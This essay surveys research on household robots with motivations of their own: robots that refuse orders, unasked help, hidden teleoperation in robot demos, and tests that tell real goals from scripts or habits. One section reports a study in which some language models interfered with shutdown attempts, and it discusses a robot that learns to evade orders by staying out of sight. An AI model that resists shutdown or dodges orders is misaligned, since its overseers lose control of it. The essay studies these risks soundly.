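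People who thought Pepper was autonomous rated it as more sincere, at 6.4 on average against 5.2. Fallahi and colleagues found no clear difference in how reliable, capable or ethical it seemed, or in how uncomfortable it made people. Compliance was also similar when Pepper asked to see identification. Of the 16 people who thought it was autonomous, 13 showed it, as did 12 of the other 17. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference, and people may judge one polite robot differently from robots in general. Still, the results suggest that the ability to disregard commands may have caused much of the alarm that Złotowski and colleagues found.

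The reason for a refusal matters as well. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people read short stories in which someone gave a robot an unsafe command. They rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 7, with an average of 2.84 when it obeyed, 6.11 when it refused out of concern about harm to people, and 6.20 when it suggested a safer alternative. None of the robots refused for its own sake, for example to save its battery.

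People may suspect a robot of self-interest even if it has no needs. *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (2025) used stories in which a person or a robot offered a discount on a vehicle. Readers considered the seller more self-interested when the story described it as autonomous. A manufacturer that builds a robot without needs may therefore still have to persuade customers that the robot has none.

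### Help that nobody asked for

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that whether people welcome initiative from robots depends on the person, the task and who has the final say.

In *When May I Help You?*, Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026) put 28 pairs of people in an escape room with a child-sized humanoid robot. For half the pairs, the robot passed on hints but otherwise spoke only when somebody said its name. For the rest, it responded to everything anyone said and offered help after 90 seconds of silence. The talkative version led to more than three times as many interactions, but overall the two versions got similar ratings.

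Thirteen of the 14 pairs with the quieter robot solved the room, compared with 10 of the 14 with the talkative one. Vitry and colleagues report that if the robot's style made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. But that figure seems to count the two members of each pair separately, although they succeed or fail together. The figure is about 33% if each pair is counted once, so the experiment provides little evidence that the robot's talking made pairs less likely to succeed.

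People with little experience of robots found the talkative version more competent and felt less uncomfortable with it, while those with more experience thought the quieter version more intelligent. Extroverts also liked the quieter one better. Vitry and colleagues suggest that people prefer a robot that supplies what they lack, such as confidence in an unfamiliar situation. This is plausible, but they made many comparisons between small groups, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

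Unasked help can also create work. Patel and Chernova tested several methods in simulated households where a language model decided whether a resident would accept, undo or redirect what the robot had done. One earlier method did well when its developers compared its choices with recorded routines, but in this test residents had to undo so much that they performed about 160% more actions than they would have without a robot. Patel and Chernova's own method reduced residents' actions by about 18%, but for another 12% of their usual actions, residents had to move an object that the robot had put in the wrong place. The robots gained nothing for themselves by acting, so the trouble they caused came only from poor predictions.

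At home, people often want a robot to check with them first. *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026) explored furniture that moves by itself. People wanted it to ask before it moved or closed a drawer, and to explain where it was going and why. They welcomed unprompted help with routines such as taking medication, or when their hands were full. In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025), 199 of 200 people wanted a robot coach to ask in advance before it shared information about them, and many wanted it to ask again at the time.

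The review *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) reports that people accept a robot more readily when its initiative has limits and they can opt out at any time. Bad experiences often came more from interruptions or a feeling of being monitored than from the robot's inaccuracy. Unasked help can also be insulting. An older man might well feel insulted if his robot started buttering his toast, for example. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) is about AI assistants, but it draws on research about help between people, which suggests that unasked help can imply that the recipient isn't competent.

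It also matters who decides what the robot will do. According to *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), people can keep their sense of control over a household robot if they program it themselves instead of having a third party control it. This somewhat supports the idea of robots that learn their purpose from the family. If a manufacturer installs the robot's motivations, the family might feel that an outsider is in charge, though the study did not test that.

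### A curious robot on a table

The most direct evidence about a motivation of the robot's own comes from a toy. Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2021), in *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, used a BB8, a ball-shaped robot modelled on a *Star Wars* character. They gave it an intrinsic motivation to increase its predictive information:

predictive information = uncertainty about the next sensor reading − uncertainty that remains once the last reading is known

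Suppose a sensor has four possible readings. If all four are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits, the same as for two coin tosses. A robot that stands still always gets the same reading, so it scores 0 − 0 = 0. One that moves at random scores 2 − 2 = 0, because the last reading doesn't help predict the next. One that moves so that the four readings repeat in a fixed order scores 2 − 0 = 2. The motivation therefore favours movements that are varied but predictable.

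Twenty-four people spent about five minutes with this robot and five with a comparison version, in varying order. Both started with a network that controlled their movements, but only the motivated robot's network kept changing during the session. The robots moved around a small table with a wall at the edge, and people could nudge them with a wand. The researchers asked participants only to find out whether the two robots behaved differently, so that nobody would judge the robots by how well they did a job.

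People rated the motivated robot about 0.8 points higher for warmth on a seven-point scale, and about 0.4 points higher for likeability on a five-point scale. They rated the two robots equally competent. Warmth, which covers qualities such as friendliness, seems to affect what people choose. Scheunemann, Cuijpers and Salge (2020), in *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior*, found that ratings of warmth and competence best predicted which robot behaviour people preferred.

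The difference may come partly from how the robots moved. The motivated robot could reverse and wobble, while software kept the other upright and moving forwards. Scheunemann and colleagues accept that this might be why the motivated robot seemed more lifelike, but they attribute most of its warmth to the motivation. They cite their exploratory study, *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), in which people found the motivated robot warmer even though the comparison robot seemed slightly more lifelike. But that difference in warmth was not statistically significant.

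In the exploratory study, one side of the table had no wall, and the robot couldn't sense the edge. When it rolled towards people, they thought it was trying to kill itself, and they rated it less intelligent than the comparison robot. They evidently expected a sensible robot to look after itself, so a robot that visibly protects itself might seem more competent. That would be a modest point in favour of giving robots needs.

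These experiments tested curiosity, which is a motivation but not a need. They provide some evidence about whether such robots are welcome, but none about whether they are hard to direct, because nobody gave the robots orders. The simulated Reachy that babbled for its teddy did have needs, but Heikkinen and colleagues didn't compare it with a version without needs.

### Do needs make a robot harder to direct?

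None of these experiments tested how robots that differed only in their needs responded to orders, so the evidence on whether needs make robots harder to direct is indirect. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some language models with a simple task and no built-in drive to survive have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Leaving needs out of a robot therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be deferential.

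Their opponents have a problem too, because a need can give a robot another reason to resist, like the private benefit from staying on in the off-switch game. Adding such a benefit to a robot that already has a reason to finish its task strengthens its incentive to resist.

How much harder the robot is to direct depends on the priorities its designer sets. Suppose a designer borrows Schermerhorn and Scheutz's method and gives obedience a constant priority of 0.5. If the priority of recharging is 1 minus the battery's charge (as a fraction), the robot will put charging ahead of orders whenever its battery is below 50%, and the family will find it very hard to direct. If the designer caps the priority of recharging at 0.4, it can never override an order and affects only what the robot does when it has no orders, but a family that keeps the robot busy could then run its battery flat.

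A cap would work less well if the robot could learn to avoid orders. The robot might reduce its need for charge as effectively by staying out of a parent's sight as by disobeying, without refusing an order. A designer would have to check for this over weeks of ordinary use, since it might not show up in a short test.

### What a home trial would have to vary

Trials in homes have either been short or not tested the effect of a robot's motivations. For *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), researchers left a robot that gave reminders with eight families for about four days each. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026) describes an eight-week trial that randomly assigned autistic children to keep a small talking robot or give it up. This shows that a longer randomised trial is feasible, but the trial varied only whether the children had a robot and not the robot's motivations.

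To test the effect of motivations, researchers would give families the same robot with the same skills and vary only whether it had needs or curiosity of its own. They would also have to describe the robot to every family in the same way, because Złotowski and colleagues found that a description alone can affect attitudes. They could record how often people had to repeat an order, how quickly the robot stopped when told to, and how often people undid its work. Some orders should conflict with the robot's needs, such as a request for help upstairs when its battery is at 15%. People accept that phones need charging, but they might be less accepting of a robot that leaves them to charge itself.

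The trial should last several months, since families who like a robot in the first week may find it irritating by the tenth. At the end, the researchers could ask each family whether it wanted to keep the robot. If 80% would keep one version and 60% the other, the researchers would need about 80 families with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

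## How to tell an autonomous choice from a script or a remote operator

A trial that compares robots with different motivations would be worthless if someone was steering them remotely, and it would also mislead if they were running scripts their designers wrote for it. Watching a robot closely is a poor way to detect either, because a skilled operator or a well-rehearsed script can make its behavior look exactly like the result of its own decision.

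### Who is steering?

At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots danced, served drinks and chatted with guests. The Dutch technology site Tweakers describes a video in which a guest asked one of them whether it was under remote control. A voice from the robot replied that a human was assisting it and that it wasn't yet fully autonomous. The blogger Robert Scoble said a Tesla engineer had told him that people were partly assisting the robots, although AI controlled their walking. Tesla neither confirmed nor denied that people were in control.

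If Scoble was right, the performance was partly autonomous, with software keeping the robots upright while people spoke for them and perhaps decided which guest to serve. Such a robot carries out some actions on its own, but a person judges what matters.

A year later, 1X launched NEO as a consumer-ready household robot. According to an AFP report in The Standard, a person off to the side was steering it. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a short film with notes, reports that when the *Wall Street Journal* tested NEO, an operator with a virtual-reality headset controlled it from another room. Bernt Børnich of 1X replied to critics that everything the launch video presented as AI was fully autonomous, and the reviewer Marques Brownlee agreed that the company had labelled two such scenes. These accounts are compatible, because each label covered only one scene and a viewer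 may remember only that the robot put away the dishes.

Robots learn from recordings of their operators, so the software may eventually make the same movements by itself. A film of the robot would look much the same whether an operator or the software was controlling it.

At a robotics conference in Boston in May 2026, Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, said that most of the humanoids people see are either teleoperated or limited to very specific paths and chores, AFP reported. This is one supplier's impression. In late October 2026, Token Runner checked the labels on ten popular videos from six robot makers. Three videos, all from Figure, were labelled as showing an autonomous robot. One was partly labelled, five had no such label, and the site couldn't check the tenth. The sample is small, and a label records only what a company says about its robot.

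In Figure's trials in strangers' homes, an attempt counts as a failure if a person has to step in for safety. This rule is more informative than a label because it specifies what would count against Figure's claim, although Figure does the counting itself.

Robot competitions need similar rules. China Daily's *Hands off! Do robots do it all by themselves?* (2026) promotes robots that work in laboratories and competition arenas "without human intervention." That phrase could mean that nobody may steer the robot, that nobody may touch it, or that a person may press only an emergency stop. A robot that chooses its own path round a racecourse shows more autonomy than one that keeps its balance while a person steers, even if both finish in the same time.

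### A fixed reaction that looks like a goal

A robot with no operator may still not be choosing anything. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a 2011 essay, describes a hypothetical robot that rolls forward, sweeps its camera and fires a laser at anything blue enough. Onlookers would naturally conclude its goal is to rid the world of blue objects.

Suppose a robot's program contains only the instruction to fire at whatever looks blue. In a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram, the robot shoots at the hologram again and again, without effect, and ignores the projector. If somebody covers its camera with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it shoots yellow things. It doesn't resist the lens or correct for it, because it has no instruction to do so.

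In ordinary surroundings, this fixed reaction and a real goal of removing blue objects would lead to the same shots. The hologram only partly separates them. A commenter on the essay described a robot that does have the goal of reducing the amount of blue but would behave identically, firing at the hologram because it pictures the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and always predicts that a shot will change a cell's colour. A tester who sees a robot fail therefore has to find out separately what the robot knows.

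### Making a reward worthless

Psychologists face the same problem with rats. A hungry rat may press a lever because it wants the food the lever delivers, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the movement. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) describes a way to distinguish these explanations.

Using a method called outcome devaluation, researchers trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Later, away from the lever, they fed some of the rats the pellets and then gave them an injection that made them ill, and these rats went off the pellets. Other rats also had pellets and illness, but at different times, so they had no reason to connect the two. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had gone off the pellets pressed it less.

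The lever produced no pellets during the final test, so the rats could not learn by trial and error that pressing now brought something nasty. A rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that the lever brings pellets, and that pellets are now bad. Its behaviour therefore reflected the pellets' current value to it. A rat guided only by past rewards for pressing would have kept pressing.

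*Navigation through the complex world* (2023), a review of research on decision-making, reports that extensively trained animals often keep working for a reward they no longer want. Psychologists call this a habit. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out that the same action can come from a goal, a habit or both, so the cause is hard to infer from behaviour alone. Long training doesn't always produce a habit, though. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, cite five failed attempts to create habits in healthy people through very long training.

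Passing the test doesn't prove that an animal plans ahead either. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that an animal could store a prediction of where each action eventually leads and keep a separate record of what each result is worth. When the pellets lose their value, the animal can update that record and choose correctly without any new planning. A tester could detect this by changing where the actions lead. For example, after watching someone swap the contents of two cupboards, a household robot that plans should go to the other cupboard for cereal, but one relying on an old prediction might not. Both robots could still be basing their choice on what the cereal is worth now.

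### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

The rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment had at least been ill after eating the pellets. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether an animal could respond to a new value it had never experienced.

In their experiment, a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After the rats had received the salt water at least 50 times, the researchers gave them injections that imitate the body's signals of a severe salt shortage, a state the rats had never been in before.

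The next day, the salt lever came out again, this time without salt water. The rats approached it the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. They showed no new interest in the lever that signaled nothing, so the shortage hadn't simply made them more active. Once their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its appeal.

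A program that valued the lever by averaging past experience couldn't have done this. If each of 50 squirts had scored −1, the average would still be −1 after an injection, because the injection doesn't change past scores. The rats must have combined what the lever signalled with what their bodies needed at the time. This judgement of present importance resembles the calculation in Keramati and Gutkin's model, where the same food gives a larger reward when the animal is hungrier.

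Rats don't always adjust their choices to a new need. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an essay on the neuroscience of motivation, contrasts the Dead Sea salt experiment with one in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. When the researchers tested them thirsty instead of hungry, only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever.

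In another experiment, rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing a lever for food when they were full, but rarely opened the flap to reach it. They seemed to take their fullness into account only at the last step. The essay suggests that inborn circuits respond to results seconds away but influence earlier steps much less. A robot could also take its current state into account for some actions and not others, so testing only the last action in a chain would be a mistake.

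The essay also attributes the rats' response to salt to an inborn rule, which makes sense because a salt shortage can kill. The rats got this rule from evolution, as a robot might get one from an engineer or a family, and applied it to a situation they had never encountered.

### Tests for a household robot

With suitable changes, testers could use these methods on the family's robot. Each of the tests below is mainly useful against one rival explanation.

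| What the testers do | Rival explanation | What a robot that judges present importance should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cut or log the remote link | a person is steering | carry on as before |
| Move objects midway | a fixed sequence of movements | adjust to the new positions |
| Make the result worthless | a habit | stop working for it |
| Change the robot's charge or the family's situation | a fixed list of priorities | change the order of its tasks |
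| Give no instruction and stage an unforeseen event | memorised cases | respond if the event matters |

Cutting the link would exclude a remote operator, but it could also disable an autonomous robot whose AI model runs in a data centre. In that case, an independent engineer could leave the link on and record every message the robot receives, including short-range signals from people in the same room. The record should separate commands that move an arm from commands that assign the robot a task. If a person told the robot to clear the stairs and software did the rest, the robot carried out the task by itself but did not decide that it mattered.

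A tester could rule out a fixed sequence of movements by moving the toy box while the robot is carrying the toy. A robot that only repeats recorded movements will drop the toy where the box used to be. The blue-minimizing robot would pass this kind of test, because it aims at blue things wherever they are.

In a devaluation test, suppose a robot has put out milk for breakfast every morning for a month. One evening, a parent tells it that the milk has gone sour. The next morning, testers record whether it still puts out the milk, with nobody there to refuse it. An identical robot hears instead that the orange juice has gone off. If both robots stop putting out milk, bad news about any food may simply disrupt their routine.

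Schulz and Scheuber propose a similar experiment for AI agents. They would train one copy briefly and another for much longer, then make a reward worthless and test both without feedback. If only the copy with longer training kept working for the reward, that would suggest a habit. They would also test whether each copy still knew which action earned which reward. Without this check, a tester could wrongly blame habit when a household robot put out the milk, though it might have done so by mistake because it had lost track of where the milk was.

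A robot might also stop serving the milk because a written rule forbids spoiled food. Rules and priority lists are harder to exclude, so the testers need to vary the circumstances. They could leave a toy on the stairs and dishes in the sink, set the battery at 80%, 30% or 2%, and have the child awake, asleep or away for the night. A robot with a fixed list of charging, then stairs, then dishes will follow that order in all nine combinations. A robot that judges what is most important at the moment should clear the stairs first when the child is awake and the battery is at 80%, but it might start with the dishes when everyone is out.

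A longer list could include exceptions for all nine combinations, so the testers should also try something like the salt experiment. Suppose the family has always scolded the robot for opening windows in winter. One day the kitchen fills with smoke. A robot that has learned only that opening windows leads to scolding will leave them shut, but one that works out what an open window would do now could open one immediately.

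A similar test would work for the robot's own needs. A robot that has learned to avoid a radiator because heat damages its motors might seek it out the first time its battery gets cold in a freezing garage. Testers could change the robot's condition and the family's situation separately to find out which affects its choices.

To rule out memorised responses, people who had no part in designing the robot should invent an event after the designers have finished the software. The robot should receive no instruction, and the testers should repeat the same evening without the event for comparison. Activity alone is little evidence of a choice, since the models that Jang and colleagues tested moved a robot arm even without an instruction. If a robot wanders into the kitchen on 60% of quiet evenings and 65% of evenings when a pipe leaks, the difference is hardly evidence that it noticed the leak.

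Robots that use language models make this test harder, because their training text describes many household accidents. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies, most of which described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies of text-trained machines ruled out the possibility that the machine was producing what one would predict from its training text.

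One proposed check is to ask models from other developers to predict a study's result. In one study, GPT-4's anxiety scores rose after stories about trauma and fell after relaxation texts. Three models that had taken no part in the study predicted both changes, including their approximate size, for a person reading the same texts. The scores therefore can't establish whether GPT-4 had a state resembling anxiety.

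Testers could give several other models the same description of the leaking pipe. If every model's answer is to turn off the water, the robot may have done so because people often write about doing that. The family would presumably be happy with that, but to find out whether the robot can work out what matters without such help, the testers would need an event that no text describes. They could build a shelf that tilts towards the stairs whenever somebody switches on a particular lamp, then see whether the robot connects the lamp with the things that fall on the steps.

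### Scoring how well a goal explains behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure of how strongly a system's behaviour points to a goal. It builds on Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. The measure compares predictions based on a supposed goal, written as a utility function, with predictions based on pure chance.

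Suppose the toy is sometimes to the robot's left and sometimes to its right, and the robot goes towards it a fraction *p* of the time. Someone who knows nothing about its goals can only give each direction a probability of 0.5. Someone who assumes that it wants the toy, but sometimes makes mistakes, can do better. The score is the average improvement, measured in natural logarithms:

score = *p* × ln(*p* / 0.5) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*) / 0.5)

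If the robot goes towards the toy 80% of the time, the score is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19.

| How often the robot goes towards the toy | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A robot that never goes towards the toy also scores 0.69, because a wish to avoid the toy predicts its behaviour just as well. The score therefore measures how unlikely the pattern is to be an accident, whether the robot approaches the toy or avoids it. Reaching an easy goal provides less evidence. In a simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues found that ideal behaviour scored lower as they enlarged the area that counted as success, because more ways of moving would reach it. By the same reasoning, putting a toy in one particular box is stronger evidence of a robot's goal than leaving it anywhere off the stairs.

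The blue-minimizing robot would get a high score in a world without holograms. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a supposed goal can predict behaviour well in one set of circumstances and badly in another. They suggest that real goals might be those that still predict behaviour when circumstances change, but leave this to future research. The household tests change the circumstances.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations for how a simulated triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The first is that the triangle is a "device," and a table of reactions determines its next move from what is in front of it and the move it has just made. The second is that it is an "agent" heading for one of the balloons, perhaps with some mistakes. A program gives the two explanations equal odds at first, then updates the odds based on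 the triangle's path.

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable if it was an agent as if it was a device. When it ran in circles or turned each time it met a wall, the device explanation fit much better. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because a device following a table of simple reactions was even less likely to take that path.

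In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The program classified the triangle as an agent only when its analysis allowed for changes of goal. A household robot should also change goals sometimes, such as by leaving the dishes if a child heads for the stairs. A method that assumed the robot had a single goal could mistake that sensible interruption for a mechanical reaction.

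Orseau and colleagues don't require an agent to have a goal stored inside it. They give the example of the part of AlphaGo that can choose a strong move without looking ahead. Saying that its goal is to win at Go is more useful than listing its millions of internal numbers, because the list would be far longer. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when cold" and "keep the room near the target" are about equally simple. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids. A kitchen offers far more possible goals than those grids do.

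In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. A robot that moves a toy from the stairs to the toy box might be trying to clear the stairs or to fill the box. A tester could put an empty carton on the stairs and see whether the robot moves it, but there will always be finer distinctions, such as whether the robot aims to keep the stairs clear all night or only until bedtime.

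They also point out that these measures usually treat other agents' behaviour as fixed. A robot might leave the toy alone because it expects a parent to pick it up, and a score based on its movements would then make it look indifferent. Their objections show that a score depends on which goals and circumstances researchers choose to consider. A family can still find out whether a robot will stop serving sour milk without listing all its possible goals.

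Poor skill can also hide a robot's goal. A robot that drops half the toys it tries to move may have a clear goal but a weak grip. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method from Everitt and colleagues that tries to separate skill from goals by first measuring what a system can do, then checking how fully it uses those abilities for a task.

### Looking inside the machine

Engineers can also examine a robot's software while it acts. With a simple robot like Maggie, they can read the drives and see which motivation is dominant. The contents of large neural networks aren't labeled this way, so researchers have to work out what the internal activity represents.

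*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined both approaches to study a language model moving through a maze towards a goal. Rotating or mirroring the maze did not significantly change the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key.

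This resembles a habit left over from training, since keys in games usually open something, but it could also come from an error in how the model represented the maze. Arghal and colleagues trained separate programs to interpret the model's internal activity in simpler mazes and recovered a rough map that included the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map, so some of its mistakes may have been sensible moves based on wrong information.

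Finding a map inside a model doesn't prove that the map guides its actions, because the model could contain information that it never uses. Schulz and Scheuber suggest a more direct test for agents that keep working for a worthless reward, in which researchers switch off the pathway that links a cue straight to a response. If a habit had been overriding the agent's knowledge that the reward was worthless, the agent should then stop working. The test requires researchers to separate the habit pathway from the one that uses this knowledge, which may be impossible in some networks.

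Internal evidence can also rule out explanations that behaviour leaves open. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compared recordings from real fruit flies with simulated flies trained with 20 kinds of intrinsic motivation and no outside reward. In real flies, brain activity weakly predicts whether the fly will turn left or right about 8 to 15 seconds later. Some simulated flies behaved predictably or matched the real flies' average turning but lacked this advance signal. Simulated flies motivated to develop several distinct ways of behaving matched the real ones best overall. Kutscher and colleagues conclude that average movements and predictability alone can't identify the cause of spontaneous behaviour.

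### Scripts without end and goals without proof

A script that covers enough situations could pass any finite series of tests. If ten yes-or-no facts describe the state of a home, there are only 1,024 combinations, and a designer could store a response to each. With 40 such facts there are about 1.1 trillion, which makes a complete list much less plausible. Such a list is still possible in principle, and a robot that used it would behave just like a robot that worked out every response.

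Testers can at least make an incomplete script likely to fail by choosing situations at random after the designers have finished the software. A script that covers half of all situations has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 such tests. One that covers 90% has a 12% chance, but 100 tests would reduce this to less than one in 30,000.

The opposite danger is to see goals everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anything with completely fixed behaviour gets the highest possible score if its goal can be to do exactly what it does. An old washing machine, for example, would get a perfect score for pursuing the goal of rinsing and spinning. They avoid this by measuring goals only in terms of selected results, such as where the toy ends up. But researchers must choose those results, and a robot with a goal they hadn't thought of could look aimless.

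It is even harder to show that a motivation is the robot's own in the sense of serving no further goal. Suppose the robot clears the stairs only to keep the child safe, and clearing them is the only way its actions affect her safety. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such a case, the robot's behaviour will score at least as high on their measure of goal-directedness for clear stairs as for the child's safety. The score therefore can't show whether the robot values something for its own sake or as a means to something else.

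Devaluation may help, but it can't settle why the robot clears the stairs. The testers could board up the staircase so that nobody can fall but the robot can still reach the toys. If it stops clearing them, it was probably doing so for safety. If it continues, it may value clear stairs for their own sake, or it may be acting from habit. If the testers then block its usual method and it finds another, that would count against habit. Even then, it might be clearing the stairs for some other reason, such as an old request from a parent who likes them tidy.
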